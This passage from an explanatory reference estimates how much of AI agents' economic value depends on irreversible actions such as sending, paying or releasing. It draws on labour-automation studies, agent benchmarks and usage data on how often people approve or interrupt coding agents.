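The usual way to estimate how much work agents could do is to count hours. In November 2025 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours (Lichtenberg 2025, *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*). NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* gives the split as 44% for agents and 13% for robots. The estimate assumes that companies reorganise their work around automation. It doesn't measure how much companies have already automated or predict how many jobs will disappear.

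In McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us*, "agents" are all machines that can automate nonphysical work and "robots" are all machines that can automate physical work, whether or not they use AI. Ordinary payroll software could therefore count as an agent. According to Think Insights' *McKinsey on Agents and Robots*, about two thirds of US work hours are nonphysical, and machines could take over about two thirds of those, which gives the 44%. By the same arithmetic, robots could take over about 39% of the physical hours.

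Hours are a poor measure of how much work is irreversible because the irreversible step often takes almost no time. If a purchasing manager compares suppliers for eight hours and accepts an offer in one minute, the acceptance takes 0.2% of the time, but without it the company gets no supplies. An estimate of automatable hours would be almost the same whether an agent did the whole job or left the acceptance to a person.

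Studies based on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, have the same problem. The database has nearly 19,000 occupation-task pairs. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used seven language models to label each pair as exposed to AI if an AI system could at least halve the time the task takes without reducing quality. The models split each task into two to five parts and based the overall label on the part that takes up most of the time. This sensibly stops a minor part from deciding the label, but signing a contract or pressing "send" usually takes too little of the time to affect it.

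Some tasks also need software connections that companies haven't built yet, such as access to internal data or links to a company's systems. The number of workers who count as exposed depends heavily on how much weight these tasks get. Suppose an AI system could now speed up tasks that take 40% of an occupation's working time, and tasks that take another 30% with new connections. The occupation is 40% exposed if the second group isn't counted, 55% if it gets half weight and 70% if it gets full weight. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the right weight can't be determined from data. An agent that has to complete an order or change a customer's account will often need such a connection, so the choice of weight particularly affects committing work.

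O\*NET asks workers how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that was "not readily correctable". This is close to asking about irreversibility, but it measures the harm a mistake could do, and the answers describe whole occupations. A nurse may give a very high score because of a few injections, even though mistakes in much of the day's work are easy to correct. To find out how many tasks require an irreversible act, someone would have to rate each task.

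People also use AI for far fewer tasks than it is estimated to be capable of doing. In the usage data that Mouchel and colleagues matched to O\*NET, 7.6% of the tasks had a positive score for Claude use. The other 92.4% include tasks that people do with other companies' AI systems and tasks with too few recorded uses to count. Even so, the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions among today's tool calls is little evidence of the rate in work that agents have hardly started to do.

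### Instructions that people have given their agents

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for work that people had deliberately set up an agent to do. They used "skills", which are files that describe a particular job and tell an agent how to do it. They started with about 3.8 million skills from public GitHub projects and kept 887,568 after removing those that were unavailable, duplicated, too short, not in English or unrelated to work. Software then compared the meaning of each skill's short description with 17,951 O\*NET tasks, and Lee and colleagues combined the results into a score for each of 748 occupations.

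The score shows which occupations' tasks most closely resemble published skills. It doesn't measure the share of work that agents do, and a high score doesn't mean anyone has used the skills. People who publish skills on GitHub are also more technical than most workers.

The short descriptions don't always show whether the agent or a person takes the irreversible step. A skill described as handling customer invoices might have the agent send them or leave drafts for a person. The full instructions would often make this clear, so researchers could search them for steps such as sending, paying or publishing. That would give a direct count of the jobs in which people have told an agent to take an irreversible step, but not the value of those jobs.

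Lee and colleagues' results suggest that counting jobs equally would distort the picture of value. The score rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls as pay rises among those that require a master's degree or more. An hour of work costs more in the best-paid occupations, yet their tasks look less like the skills people have published. Lee and colleagues suggest that these tasks may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may be choosing how quickly to turn their work into fixed routines.

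### Benchmarks that grade files

Some agent benchmarks put a price on work, but they mostly measure the work before anyone has committed to using it. For OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their fields. Experts then compared an AI system's output, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 real freelance projects with a total price of more than $140,000. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files.

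An agent can get full marks on either benchmark without filing the brief in court or airing the finished advertisement. Graders can review or reject a file without affecting anything outside the test, which is sensible because comparing two briefs shouldn't put a client's case at risk. But it means that the benchmarks can't show what share of the value of agents' work depends on irreversible acts.

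The freelance prices show that people will pay for work that comes before an irreversible act. A client who buys an advertisement owns something useful even if they postpone the campaign, and a second freelancer could finish a design that the first one started. But the client expects to use the advertisement eventually, and would probably pay much less for one that nobody could ever show.

The share of value that requires irreversible actions therefore depends on how far one follows the work. A finished file is worth its full price when it is delivered to the client, even if nothing irreversible has happened yet. If one follows the file until it affects the public, nearly all commercial work depends on someone taking an irreversible action, such as airing the advertisement or shipping the product.

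### A rough range for value

None of these studies estimates the share of value that depends on an irreversible act, so the estimate below is this reference's own. It divides the current work of software agents into three groups and leaves out robots. It uses software's share of Anthropic's tool calls as a rough stand-in for software's share of value. The equal split of the other half between the other two groups is an assumption, as are the ranges in the last two columns.

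| Kind of work | Assumed share of agents' value | Part that needs an irreversible act by someone | Part that needs the agent to take that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 60–95% | 0–5% |
| Messages, sales and deals | 25% | 90–100% | 20–60% |
| Internal analysis and documents | 25% | 10–50% | 0–5% |
| All three | 100% | 55–85% | 5–19% |

The totals are weighted averages. At the low end, for example, 50% × 60% + 25% × 90% + 25% × 10% gives 55%.

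Most commercial software earns nothing until users have it, so the range for software starts at 60%. The range ends below 100% because companies also get value from prototypes, tests and small internal tools that no outsider uses. The agent rarely has to make the release itself, since one person can approve a release that contains weeks of the agent's work.

Messages and deals have little value until the other party receives them, so nearly all of that value depends on an irreversible action. How much of it requires the agent to act without a person's approval depends on volume and speed. A person can approve a large contract, but a company whose agent answers hundreds of thousands of chats would lose much of the savings if someone had to read each reply before it was sent. This is why the range is as wide as 20% to 60%.

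Internal analysis is the hardest to judge. A sales forecast can be useful to a manager who decides to change nothing, but a comparison of two suppliers has little use if the company never buys from either. A person can almost always make the decision that comes after the analysis.

About half to five sixths of the value requires somebody to take an irreversible action, but only a twentieth to a fifth requires the agent to take it. People could keep taking the rest of these actions with fairly little extra time, at least while companies can find people who review them properly.

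If messages, sales and deals made up half of the value and software only a quarter, the share that needs an irreversible act by someone would rise only slightly, to between 63% and 86%, but the share that needs the agent itself to take that act would nearly double, to between 10% and 33%. So if agents move from programming into customer service, far more of their value will depend on acts that nobody has time to approve.

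Including physical work would also raise that share. McKinsey estimates that machines could take over 57% of work hours, and robots account for 13 of those percentage points, or about 23% of the total. A driverless car has to take irreversible actions itself, because a person who took the last step for it would be driving. Warehouse robots can put most items back. If 20% to 60% of robots' value requires the machine to act irreversibly, and hours are used as a proxy for value, then combining the robots with the agents in the table gives a share between 8% and 28%.

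Tool calls may be a poor measure of value, since a programmer's agent can make 100 calls to fix a small bug while a sales agent closes a large deal in five. Someone who thinks software contributes 30% of the value rather than 50% can use that figure in the table. A company could make a much better estimate from its own records, because it can link the calls in a task, see which ones made a commitment, and find out what the customer paid.

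### When agents commit without needing to

Companies and users can also let an agent take an irreversible action that a person could easily have taken instead. Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, shows that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Most of these actions are edits and tests that a programmer can undo, but switching off approval for everything also removes it for the few actions that are irreversible.

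Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works well for a bad edit, which the user can stop and reverse, but less well for an email, which the recipient may already be reading by the time the user sees it go out.

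Some people and agents already treat irreversible actions differently. Anthropic classified why users interrupted Claude Code and found that 7% of the time they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing, deploying or committing the code. When Claude stopped on its own, 11% of the time it was to ask for approval before acting. Neither figure measures how often users or Claude failed to stop when they should have.

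On the public API, people took part in some way in 87% of calls for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every call becomes impractical as tasks get longer. It is also mostly unnecessary if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, because a person could approve just those, about one call in 125, provided the software could identify them correctly.
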